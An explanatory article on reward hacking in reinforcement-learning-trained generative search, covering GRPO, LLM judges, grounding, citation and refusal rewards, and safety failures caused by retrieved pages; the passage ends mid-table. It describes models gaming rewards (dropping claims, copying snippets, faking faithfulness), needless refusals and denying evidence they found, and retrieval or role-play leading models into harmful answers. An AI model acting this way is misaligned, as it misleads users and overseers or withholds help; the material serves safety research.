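# Reward hacking in generative search: keeping answers grounded and safe while training for user preferences

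## How a search system writes an answer and how training rewards it

A generative search system retrieves documents for a query and writes an answer from them, instead of listing links. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train the language model that writes the answer. They score its answers for qualities such as accuracy, safety and usefulness, combine the scores into a single number called the reward, and adjust the model to increase it. The reward is only an approximate measure of what users and developers want, so training sometimes raises it while the answers get no better, or get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can be hard to notice in search because an answer that its sources no longer support may still read well.

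Older search engines rank documents by word statistics and by the links between pages, and leave the reading to the user. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, describe two later approaches. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system passes the retrieved documents to a language model, which uses them to answer. It usually retrieves once and answers once, so irrelevant documents can make the answer worse. In search agents, the model itself decides when to search again and how to reword the query.

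### The path of one query through SearchLLM

The best-documented deployed case between those two designs is SearchLLM, the model behind AI search on the Chinese content platform RedNote (Xiaohongshu). *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Most earlier industrial work had language models generate or rank product identifiers for online shops, where the possible outputs form a closed list. SearchLLM has to write free text from whatever the retrieval system returns.

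In one real query from the paper, the owner of a succulent, *Graptopetalum amethystinum*, asked why its leaves had tumour-like bumps. To answer a query like this, the model receives the query itself, the history of the user's session, and an evidence set of retrieved documents. A separate retrieval system gathers these documents from RedNote's own notes, the web and real-time tools.

The model first writes an intent plan, which splits the information need into facets and specifies how evidence should support each one. For the succulent, a plan might separate the cause of the bumps from the treatment. The model then uses the plan to select a small set of documents that are relevant, do not repeat one another and together cover the facets. It writes the answer from these documents. A single model does all three steps, and the training reward applies to the plan and the answer together.

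Wu and colleagues set three requirements for the model after analysing failures that RedNote users had reported. One is robustness to noise, such as vague queries and retrieved documents that are outdated, redundant or in conflict. In January 2026, for example, a user asked when a certain song would be free to listen to, and the retrieved documents included announcements of a radio premiere in August 2025. A baseline model's answer was to tune in to the premiere, though the date had passed. SearchLLM accounted for the date and listed platforms that already carried the song.

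The answer must also be reliable and safe. Its claims need support in the evidence set or in widely accepted background knowledge, and it has to respect safety policy, avoid contradicting itself and keep to a controllable format. Wu and colleagues treat these as "bottom-line" guarantees, and an answer that fails one is unusable. The last requirement is that the answer meet the user's needs by giving the key information early, repeating little and including an amount of detail that suits the question. When a user asked which gate to use for a scenic area, the baseline named the wrong entrance and added advice on taxi fares, motion sickness and windbreakers.

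These aims can conflict. A more detailed answer gives the user more information but also contains more claims that could be wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore seek user alignment only to the extent that it does not weaken reliability and safety. That condition is hard to express as a number that a training algorithm can use.

### Reinforcement learning, judges and rubrics

RedNote's developers began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good answers that someone has already collected. The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs no such answers because the reward provides all the guidance. For this stage, the developers assembled 500,000 combinations of query, session history and evidence set, mixing random traffic with queries that had drawn user complaints.

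Training runs in a loop, which *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes step by step. The program draws a batch of queries, and the policy, the language model being trained, writes several answers to each. A scoring system gives every answer a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the better-rewarded answers more probable and the others less so. The updated model then answers the next batch of queries.

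How far this process can be trusted depends heavily on the scoring step. For a maths problem, a program can compare the model's result with the known answer. Some properties of a search answer, such as length and formatting, are nearly as easy to check. But no simple program can check whether a paragraph on plant disease follows from the retrieved posts, or whether it addresses what the user wanted to know.

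For such judgements, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Its prompt contains the query, the answer and written instructions. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes the classical alternative as a reward model, a network that learns to output a single quality score from pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other.

The instructions often take the form of a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the succulent, a rubric might ask whether the answer names the disease, whether it identifies the right kind of organism, and whether the treatment works against that organism. In the simplest scheme the judge returns 1 or 0 for each criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

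reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is the weight developers give it. A rubric can be the same for every query, or a model can write a new one for each. Either way, developers can see which criterion an answer failed, which they couldn't tell from a single score. However, Shan and Shao point out that a rubric's wording and layout can change the scores, and that yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but coarse.

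RedNote combines both kinds of scoring. It uses a fixed list of twenty criteria, where rules check format and length and LLM judges score the other eighteen. The judges run on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and need a lot of compute. The reward system used 16 of the 18 computing nodes in the experiments. RedNote turns the scores into a reward with a different formula from the weighted sum above.

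### How GRPO compares answers

A reward of 0.7 might be excellent for a hard query and poor for an easy one, so the algorithm needs something to compare it with. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it requires a lot of memory and computation.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without the second network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same query, and the group's average reward serves as the point of comparison. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question; SearchLLM uses 16. Each answer then receives an advantage:

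advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Take four answers with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.5, so they differ from it by +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. For the standard deviation, square these differences, average them and take the square root, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells out. The squares are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, their average is 0.05, and the root is about 0.224. Dividing gives the advantages:

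| Answer | Reward | Difference from mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

Training makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less so. To keep each step small, GRPO gives no extra credit for changing the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) beyond a set limit, typically about 20% in either direction. A separate penalty helps keep the policy close to a reference model.

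The advantages depend only on differences within the group. If the rewards had been 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47, the advantages would have been the same, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches small gaps and shrinks large ones. If a judge's errors are about as large as the real differences between the answers, the division stretches those errors too. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes removing this division, along with a normalisation for answer length, on the ground that both bias training. Wu and colleagues kept both the division and the length normalisation.

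When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as Verma notes, the model learns nothing from that group. Groups with unequal rewards matter more for search, because training on them can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose all sixteen answers about the succulent are wrong, but some earn higher rewards because they are better organised. Advantage compares an answer only with the others in its group, so the best-organised wrong answer gets a positive advantage, and training makes answers like it more likely.

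SearchLLM's training also gives every token in an output the same advantage, so training on that output raises or lowers the probability of a false word along with that of the tidy headings around it. Over many queries, the algorithm can still learn to treat the two differently, provided that falsehoods lower the reward often enough.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They distinguish a proxy reward, which training maximises, from the true reward, which expresses what the designers actually want. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

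J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, π′ scores higher than π on the proxy but lower on the true objective. Training that moves from π to π′ raises the proxy score and makes the system worse. The term "reward hacking" is also used more loosely for cases where the reward rises but quality stays the same.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a worse outcome can never earn more than a better one. An incomplete reward can therefore be safe, but in this example only because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms.

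When all policies that can act at random are allowed, as language models do when they sample their words, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects.

A reward for search can still be useful, because the theorem concerns whether a reversed pair of policies exists, not whether training will ever reach it. Skalse and colleagues also describe their definition as conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a rival definition, which starts from an existing base policy and counts an optimised policy as hacking only if it does worse than that base on the true reward. This is probably the more useful test for a company deciding whether to replace the model it already runs. The definition from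 Skalse and colleagues is better for finding flaws in a reward before anyone trains on it.

Switching to a different source of reward does not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that each common source has a weakness. A reward model reduces varied human preferences to one number. An LLM judge adds the blind spots of another model. A program that checks final answers does not check how the model reached them.

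Search agents have already shown this pattern. Verma trained one on a reward that added separate scores for correctness and for behaviours such as grounding and format. Around step 500, the agent's exact-match accuracy, the share of test answers that matched the reference answer, averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. This is one developer's run with a small model, but it fits the definition. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports a related shortcut in a medical search agent, where models forced out answers, even wrong ones, to collect the reward for correct format.

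### Three answers about a succulent

The bumps on the succulent's leaves were probably anthracnose, a fungal disease. SearchLLM identified the disease as fungal and recommended cutting off the infected leaves and applying a fungicide. The baseline, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, also named anthracnose but attributed it to bacteria and recommended antibiotics, which do not work against a fungus. Both answers cited the same retrieved document for the cause, so the user could not have decided which one to believe by checking for a citation.

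From here on, we use a simplified version of this case as an example, with three answers to the same question. Answer A is brief and correctly says that the disease is fungal. Answer B is rich and well organised but calls the disease bacterial and recommends antibiotics. Answer C is a refusal, although the evidence is sufficient to answer. The scores below are invented for illustration and run from 0 to 1. Grounding and format are hard constraints, meaning that an answer that fails either one is unacceptable whatever its other merits. The four soft scores measure qualities that developers may trade against one another, such as richness and brevity.

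| Score | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Format | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Each of four soft scores | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

B gets a little credit for grounding because it names the right disease. C gets full marks for grounding only because it makes no claims about the plant that could be unsupported. Its soft scores are very low because the user learns nothing from it.

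The plant's owner needs answer A. If a policy that habitually writes answers like B earns a higher reward than one that habitually writes answers like A, the proxy and the true objective rank the two policies in opposite orders, and GRPO will push the model towards confident advice to treat a fungus with antibiotics.

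## Factual grounding: what it means and how it is scored

In the succulent example, answer A scored 1.0 for grounding and answer B scored 0.2. To assign such scores automatically, developers have to decide which properties of a claim to check. They can check whether the claim is true, or whether the evidence set supports it, meaning that someone who had read only the retrieved documents would have good reason to accept it. They can also check whether the claim has a citation, meaning a link or number that points to a source, and whether the cited source supports the claim, which the citation alone does not guarantee.

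In the real case behind the example, SearchLLM and the baseline cited the same document for different causes. One document can hardly support both, so at least one answer had a citation that did not support it. In other cases, the cited source does not exist. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* (March 2025) found that the tools fabricated links and cited copied versions of news articles.

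### Four hard cases

The table applies these distinctions to four awkward situations. The song is the one a user asked about in January 2026 in the earlier example. The rows about succulents are invented.

| Situation | Claim in the answer | True? | Does the evidence set support it? | Could a citation support it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated source | "Tune in to the premiere to hear the song" | No, the date has passed | Yes | Yes |
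| Two sources in conflict | "Bacteria cause the bumps" | No | One post does, another contradicts it | Yes, a citation of the first post |
| True claim that no source contains | "Antibiotics do not kill fungi" | Yes | No | No |
| No usable evidence | "A fungus causes the bumps" | Yes, by luck | No | No |

A judge that only compares an answer with the documents will approve the advice about the premiere. It also needs the date of the question to catch the mistake.

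When sources conflict, each claim has some support, so checking for support isn't enough to decide which one to make. The answer can report the disagreement, and both posts then support what it says. But the plant's owner still has to decide whether to buy a fungicide. To help with that, the model has to weigh how reliable each post is and judge which claim is more likely to be true.

The sentence about antibiotics may be the most useful in the answer, since it could stop the owner from buying the wrong product. A strict rule that every claim must come from the evidence set would exclude it. RedNote's developers also accept well-established knowledge, which allows the sentence, but the judge must then rely on its own memory to determine what is well established.

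When the search finds nothing useful, the best response is usually to say so. Such a response contains no unsupported claims, so it gets full marks under a score that only counts errors, as does answer C's needless refusal.

### A reward for answers without contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward. An answer earns 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, the policy answered from memory and only the checking model received the documents. The reward therefore measures whether an answer is true, as far as web pages show, rather than whether an evidence set supports it. A search developer could run the same check against the evidence set.

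The training questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and were limited to those that called for checkable facts. Up to ten web pages were retrieved and stored for each question in advance, and questions with fewer than three pages were dropped. During training, a keyword search picked the eight stored passages closest to the policy's answer. The checker, Qwen3-32B, then compared the whole answer with those passages in one pass.

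The reward requires only that the passages don't contradict an answer, which is weaker than requiring that they support it. If the passages about the succulent deal only with watering, Answer B, which mentions bacteria and antibiotics, contradicts none of them and gets a 1. If one passage describes the disease as fungal, B gets a 0. The weaker requirement helps when retrieval fails. If all the passages are irrelevant, every answer in the group gets a 1, so every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal for GRPO. A reward that required support would mark correct claims as errors and train the model on those labels.

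The main alternative to the binary reward is a continuous score such as VeriScore, which Chen and colleagues used for comparison. VeriScore splits an answer into claims and returns the share that the documents support. An answer with ten claims, one of them false, scores 0.9. If the policy adds ten true but irrelevant claims, the score rises to 0.95 even though the false claim remains. Under the binary reward, both versions score 0, and the policy can raise its score only by correcting or removing the error. Chen and colleagues found that policies trained on VeriScore drifted towards irrelevant facts and statements too general to be wrong.

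Chen and colleagues attribute their result to the combination of judging the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit. A pass-or-fail reward is not enough by itself. When they converted VeriScore to pass or fail with a threshold of 0.5, the policy's general answers still got worse. When they rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, the policy wrote correct but less relevant statements. When the same checker rated answers from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles.

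The table shows how each reward affected Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge as a proxy for human preference. The last column gives the average score on ten tests of other skills, including AlpacaEval and tests of mathematics and coding.

| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
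| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| LLM judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

In long answers, the binary reward removed only slightly more false claims than VeriScore did, but it was much better at keeping the answers useful, as measured by AlpacaEval. Training with the judge of overall quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

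The reward is probably not the only reason the skills were preserved, because Chen and colleagues also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any skill test. A developer who trained for longer might see larger losses.

A policy can easily earn this reward by making fewer claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with thirty claims has about a 21% chance of containing no errors, compared with about 60% for an answer with ten. The trained policy's biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0. Most of the dropped claims were false, since the average number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

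That outcome depended on the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model. In an ablation with the penalty's coefficient at 0.001, the policy collected rewards by giving short, uninformative answers. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this.

"I don't know" also contradicts nothing, so it scores 1. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, the trained policy declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the instructions required an answer, it was right about as often as before training, so it had mostly learned to decline where it would have been wrong. This is useful in a model that answers from memory, but more of a problem in search, where the missing fact may be in the retrieved documents and answer C would still score as high as answer A.

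### DR Tulu's citation reward

To check an answer, a user needs to know which source supports each claim. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to search several times and then write a long report with citations, with a reward for showing which source supports each claim. Each citation points to a snippet, a passage that one of the search tools returned.

The scoring starts by splitting the report into claims and listing the snippets that each claim cites. An LLM judge then gives every cited claim two scores:

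- Support, r, is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they do not.
- Relevance, p, is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not.

For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. If it does, r is 0; if not, r is 1. In both cases p is 1. The two scores combine into one value per claim:

f = 2rp ÷ (r + p)

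When r and p are both 0, f is 0 too. The formula is a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both scores are high. Let F be the average of f over all claims. Let V be the share of cited snippets that really exist among the search results, with V set to 0 if the report cites nothing. Then:

citation reward = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × V

Suppose a report about bumps on a succulent makes three claims. It first claims that anthracnose causes the bumps, and cites a post that fully supports this. It then claims that a fungicide clears the bumps within a week, but the cited post only recommends a fungicide and gives no time. Its third claim, that the disease spreads fastest in humid weather, needs a citation but has none.

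| Claim | r | p | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthracnose causes the bumps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A fungicide clears them within a week | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| It spreads fastest in humid weather | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average, F, is about 0.56. Both cited posts exist, so V is 1, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.73.

Small changes to the report show what the formula encourages. If the policy invents a source for the third claim, f stays at 0 but V falls to two-thirds, and the reward drops to 0.60, which discourages fabricated links. If the policy finds a post that supports the claim, the reward rises to about 0.93. If it deletes the claim instead, F becomes 0.83 and the reward rises to 0.90, almost as much for far less work. Saying less is again an easy way to improve the score, because the formula does not depend on how many claims the report makes or how much they matter to the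 user.

A report can also score 0.4 by citing real snippets that don't support its claims. Users may also prefer answers with more citations, so this flaw in the reward could be hard to notice. A claim that matches an outdated snippet earns full marks because the judge compares the claim only with the snippet.

### Evolving rubrics and the problem of copying

The surest way to earn the full citation reward is to copy each sentence word for word from a snippet and cite that snippet. Each copied sentence scores 1 on everything, so a report made entirely of them would earn 1.0, although the user would get only extracts, with no explanation of how they fit together.

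Shao and colleagues deal with copying through a separate part of the reward, a rubric that changes during training. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes an initial set of criteria from what it finds. The search makes the criteria more specific. With it, 56% of the criteria asserted a specific fact, compared with 22% without it. Specificity matters because a policy could use invented facts to satisfy "The response should discuss benchmarks", but not a criterion that names the benchmarks.

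At each training step, the policy writes eight answers to a question. The rubric-writing model, GPT-4.1, receives these answers, their search results and the existing criteria, and it can add new criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths the rubric has missed, and negative criteria describe bad habits, such as verbatim copying, the example Shao and colleagues give. If three of the eight answers copy, a criterion against copying lowers their rubric scores relative to the other five. The loss can outweigh the citation score they gained by copying.

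The system keeps at most five of these added criteria per question, preferring those on which the answers differ most and dropping any on which they all score the same. This limits the grading work and suits GRPO, which learns only from differences between the answers' scores. But if all eight answers copy, a criterion against copying cannot separate them, and the rubric-writing model is told to leave out such criteria. The method can therefore suppress a habit while it is spreading, but can do little about one that the policy already shows in every answer.

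Shao and colleagues do not report how often DR Tulu copied before or after. Their direct evidence for negative criteria concerns a different behavior. When they trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, some of its answers contained irrelevant Python code. The evolving rubric gained a criterion against this, which the fixed rubric lacked, and answers with code became less common.

The overall gains are large. On ScholarQA-CSv2, a test of questions about scientific literature, reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's score from 72.3 to 88.3. That score averages four measures, which moved as follows:

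| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of the test's rubric | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Answer precision | 91.0 | 98.8 |
| Citation precision | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Citation recall | 51.6 | 71.6 |

About 70% of the improvement therefore came from citations. It is less clear how much of the improvement the evolving rubrics caused. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial criteria, the average score over three tests was at most two points lower, so most of the gain did not depend on changing the rubric during training.

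The citation reward's contribution is also hard to isolate. Shao and colleagues compared a run that kept the reward with one that dropped it, from step 650 to step 1,300. The average scores over four tests were 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it, so they concluded that the rubric was responsible for most of the gains. In the main run, however, they had to turn the citation reward back on at step 3,350 because the citations were getting worse. A policy that has learned to cite well seems to continue citing well for a while without the reward, but not indefinitely.

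### Rewards for refusing

A citation reward does little for a query with no usable evidence, because it doesn't separately credit a justified refusal. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, added a reward for this case. Their questions came with retrieved documents and labels showing whether those documents contained an answer.

Training had two stages. The first used only answerable questions. A correct statement earned 0.5, a correct citation for it added 0.5, and an incorrect citation subtracted 0.5. The second stage mixed answerable and unanswerable questions in equal numbers and added the refusal reward below. A program identifies refusals by their similarity to a standard apology, measured from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.85.

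| | The model refuses | The model attempts an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The documents contain the answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| The documents do not contain it | 0.85 to 1 | 0 |

The 0.5 for an attempt is meant to discourage the easy strategy of refusing whenever in doubt, but weaker models still have more reason to be over-cautious. Let q be the chance that the documents contain the answer. A model that would give one correct, well-cited statement when they do scores 1.5q on average by attempting and about 1 − q by refusing, so it does better to refuse only when q is below 0.4. A model that would get the answer wrong even then scores only 0.5q by attempting, so it does better to refuse until q reaches two-thirds.

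An attempt earns the 0.5 even when the answer is wrong. For the succulent, answer B would therefore earn 0.5 and answer C nothing, even though B recommends a useless treatment and C does no harm.

Training helped most of the models. For Qwen3-8B on one set of questions, the score for refusing appropriately rose from 42.0 to 66.7, and the citation score rose from 74.7 to 88.0. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering gained more overall than those that did not. The order of training also mattered, and using both stages improved the overall score by an average of 6.8% over using the second stage alone.

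Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B refused almost everything before training, answering between 1% and 4% of questions. After training, it unexpectedly answered all of them, including on a test set where the documents lacked the answer to 793 of 1,000 questions. This is likely because GRPO compares responses within a group. The first stage never rewards a refusal, so a model may leave it answering everything. If every response in a group then tries to answer an unanswerable question, they all earn the same refusal reward of 0, and training has no refusal to reinforce.

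Sim and colleagues also saw signs of excessive caution. Some models gave only one or two answers when the documents contained more. In other cases, a model identified enough evidence in its written reasoning to answer the question, but then claimed in its final response that there was none. A reward based only on the final response can't distinguish such a refusal from a genuine mistake about what the documents contain.

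### Rewards for the steps before the answer

A search agent can reach a correct answer without properly using what it found. If the reward depends only on the answer, training reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as careful reading. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in Search-R1, an agent that alternates between written reasoning and searches. Search-R1's standard reward depends only on the final answer.

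One study defined three kinds of faithfulness. Each search should follow from the reasoning before it, the reasoning after a search should use what the search returned, and the final answer should follow from the last piece of reasoning. Agents trained only on final answers did well at searching in line with their reasoning but often neglected the retrieved text. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, Search-R1's reasoning made proper use of the retrieved text only 56% of the time.

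Their training method, VERITAS, adds two small terms to the reward:

reward = 1.0 × correct answer + 0.05 × reasoning uses the evidence + 0.02 × answer follows from the reasoning

The researchers left out the term for searches because the agents already scored well on it. A large judge would have been too slow for training, so they trained a smaller model to imitate one. The smaller model agreed with the larger judge on about 90% of test cases, and with one researcher's judgments on 92% of 50 examples.

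Across seven question sets, the full reward raised the share of reasoning that used the evidence from 0.608 to 0.693, and exact-match accuracy from 0.431 to 0.445. The accuracy gain is small, but it suggests that developers can make reasoning more faithful without making answers less accurate.

The new reward terms need careful weighting and timing. When Xu and colleagues applied them from the start, faithfulness rose but accuracy fell slightly. They suspect reward hacking, in which the policy focused on looking faithful before it had learned to search well. They therefore waited until the end of the first pass through the data, then raised the weights gradually. Weights above 0.05 also reduced performance. A policy could easily score well on the evidence term by paraphrasing whatever it had retrieved, whether or not this helped answer the question. The final-answer term is even easier to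 score well on, since the automatic check mainly looks for the answer's words in the preceding reasoning.

In a version of Search-R1 with an added reward for correct format, accuracy rose slightly, from 0.431 to 0.436. But the share of reasoning that used the evidence fell from 0.608 to 0.363, and the share of answers that followed from the reasoning fell from 0.808 to 0.150. A developer who tracked only accuracy and format would have missed these declines. The agent often went from one search to the next without discussing the results, then answered when it ran out of searches.

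Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) check the evidence more directly in *Chaining the Evidence*. Their agents answer questions that require several linked facts. Suppose an agent must name a scientist who studied at a university founded in a certain year and co-wrote a paper with the winner of a certain prize. The agent could look up the prizewinner's co-authors, guess the right name and never check the university.

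Their method, CaRR, breaks such a question into single statements with blanks for the unknown names. Here there would be four: the scientist studied at the university, the university dates from that year, the scientist wrote the paper with the prizewinner, and the prizewinner won that prize. An LLM judge then makes three checks:

1. Does the final response name everything that the statement leaves blank?
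2. Do the pages that the response cites fully support the completed statement?
3. Does a chain of other supported statements connect it to the final answer?

The evidence score, E, is the share of statements that pass all three checks. The agent that guessed from the co-authors might have two of its four statements pass and score 0.5. The second check stops the agent from making up names, and the third stops it from getting credit for true facts about unrelated people. An agent could also cite many pages to raise the chance that some support its claims, so the system counts at most 20 pages.

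The training reward combines E with the correctness of the final answer, C, which is 1 or 0:

reward = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × (E ÷ highest E in the group)

If another answer in the group scored 1 on evidence, the correct guess earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. A fully documented correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer earns 0 however good its citations are, because C multiplies both terms. But a correct answer with no evidence still earns 0.7, so the formula penalises missing evidence less than a wrong answer. The evidence term has the most influence when every answer in a group is correct. A reward for correctness alone would then give them all an advantage of zero, while this one still gives the better documented answers a higher advantage.

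On BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web, Zhang and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter agent scored 20.5% after supervised fine-tuning. Further training on correctness alone lowered this to 18.9%, and training with the evidence term raised it to 24.8%. In these tests, the agents could use up to 128,000 tokens per question, twice the limit in training. At the training limit, the gap was smaller, with scores of 17.9% with the evidence term and 16.0% with correctness alone. The agent trained on correctness alone gained less from the higher limit, apparently because it had learned to take shortcuts.

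The method is hard to transfer to ordinary search. It works because a program generated the training questions from linked facts, so each question has a known answer and splits cleanly into statements. A question about a sick succulent has neither property. Someone would have to decide what counts as a complete chain of evidence, and the judge would have to apply that standard reliably.

### How often public search tools make unsupported claims

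Audits of public tools suggest that the problem is common, but many of them measure whether answers are true rather than whether sources support them. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (The Deep View, 2026) reported an analysis of 4,326 Google searches using short factual questions from SimpleQA. Google's AI summaries were accurate 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, that its questions do not resemble real searches, and that the analysis used one AI model to grade another.

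NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested eleven chatbots in January on ten false claims circulating in the news and found that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard chose the claims because they were false and in circulation, so the figure is not an error rate for everyday questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news, in which accuracy differed substantially between regions and fell when the user's prompt was imperfect.

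The most direct figures on whether sources support a tool's claims come from 2025. *AI-generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* describes DeepTRACE, an audit by Pranav Narayanan Venkit of Salesforce AI Research and colleagues, which put 303 queries to public tools. In ordinary search modes, about a quarter to nearly half of the claims lacked support in the sources. For one tool that writes long research reports, the figure was 97.5%. The products have since changed, so these rates may no longer hold. The 2026 accuracy figures cannot replace them, because a tool can give the right answer and cite a page that does not contain it.

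An audit of a finished product also cannot show why a claim lacks support. The search may have returned poor documents, the model may have relied on its memory, or training may have rewarded fuller answers more than grounded ones. To show that the reward is the cause, researchers have to train the same model with and without it and compare the results, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial search tool.

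## Safety constraints on searches and answers

An answer can pass every grounding check and still cause harm. Suppose a user asks how to track someone's location without their consent, and the evidence set includes court records describing how stalkers did it. An accurate, correctly cited summary would score perfectly on grounding and also work as a guide to stalking. Better grounding makes such an answer more dangerous because the instructions are more likely to work.

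A safety score needs its own standard. A grounding judge compares the answer with the documents, while a safety judge compares it with a policy on harmful content, such as help with crimes or exposure of private information. An answer can describe a malicious page accurately and still send the user to it, even when the question was harmless. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* reports that seven public AI search engines often included malicious links in answers to harmless queries, though they were still safer than traditional search engines.

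### How retrieval leads to harmful answers

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kidnap someone in New York. A model without search typically refuses. A search agent may instead look up recent kidnapping cases, perhaps to explain the legal consequences, and find reports that describe how the kidnappers operated. With those details in its context, the model may drop its original plan and summarise the methods, staying consistent with its sources.

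In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested how retrieved pages affect a model's answers. They gave eight open-weight models 320 harmful requests, each with a web page to consult, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Page given to the model | Average harmfulness |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated topic | 1.72 |
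| A relevant page that opposes the harmful act | 2.25 |
| A relevant page that directly enables it | 2.91 |

Enabling pages made answers the most harmful, which fits the idea that models stay consistent with their sources. But consistency is probably only part of the explanation, because pages full of warnings also made answers more harmful, often with harmful details that weren't on the page. In one case, a page for fire wardens about evacuation and incident reporting led a model to write a detailed bomb threat that it had previously refused to write. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page activates harmful knowledge the model already has. When they masked the topic's keywords and left the warnings in place, the model refused again.

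Average harmfulness was higher when the models fetched the page in response to the harmful request (2.66) than when they fetched it in response to a harmless message and then received the harmful request (2.44). A model that has already searched in response to a request seems less likely to refuse it. Opposing pages had a much smaller effect on some commercial models, at less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet.

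### What training for usefulness did

Zhan and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with and without search, and then trained it as a search agent. One training run used only factual questions and rewarded correct answers, with a small penalty for bad formatting. Another used their method, SafeSearch, which also rewards safety.

The harmful requests came from three test sets: 919 from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), 313 from StrongREJECT, and 500 from WildTeaming, whose requests use tricks such as role-play to get past a model's safety training. An LLM judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The factual questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Bamboogle. In the table, the first three numeric columns show the percentage of harmful answers, and the last three show the percentage of correct answers.

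| Setup | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 | 39.2 | 19.7 | 32.8 |
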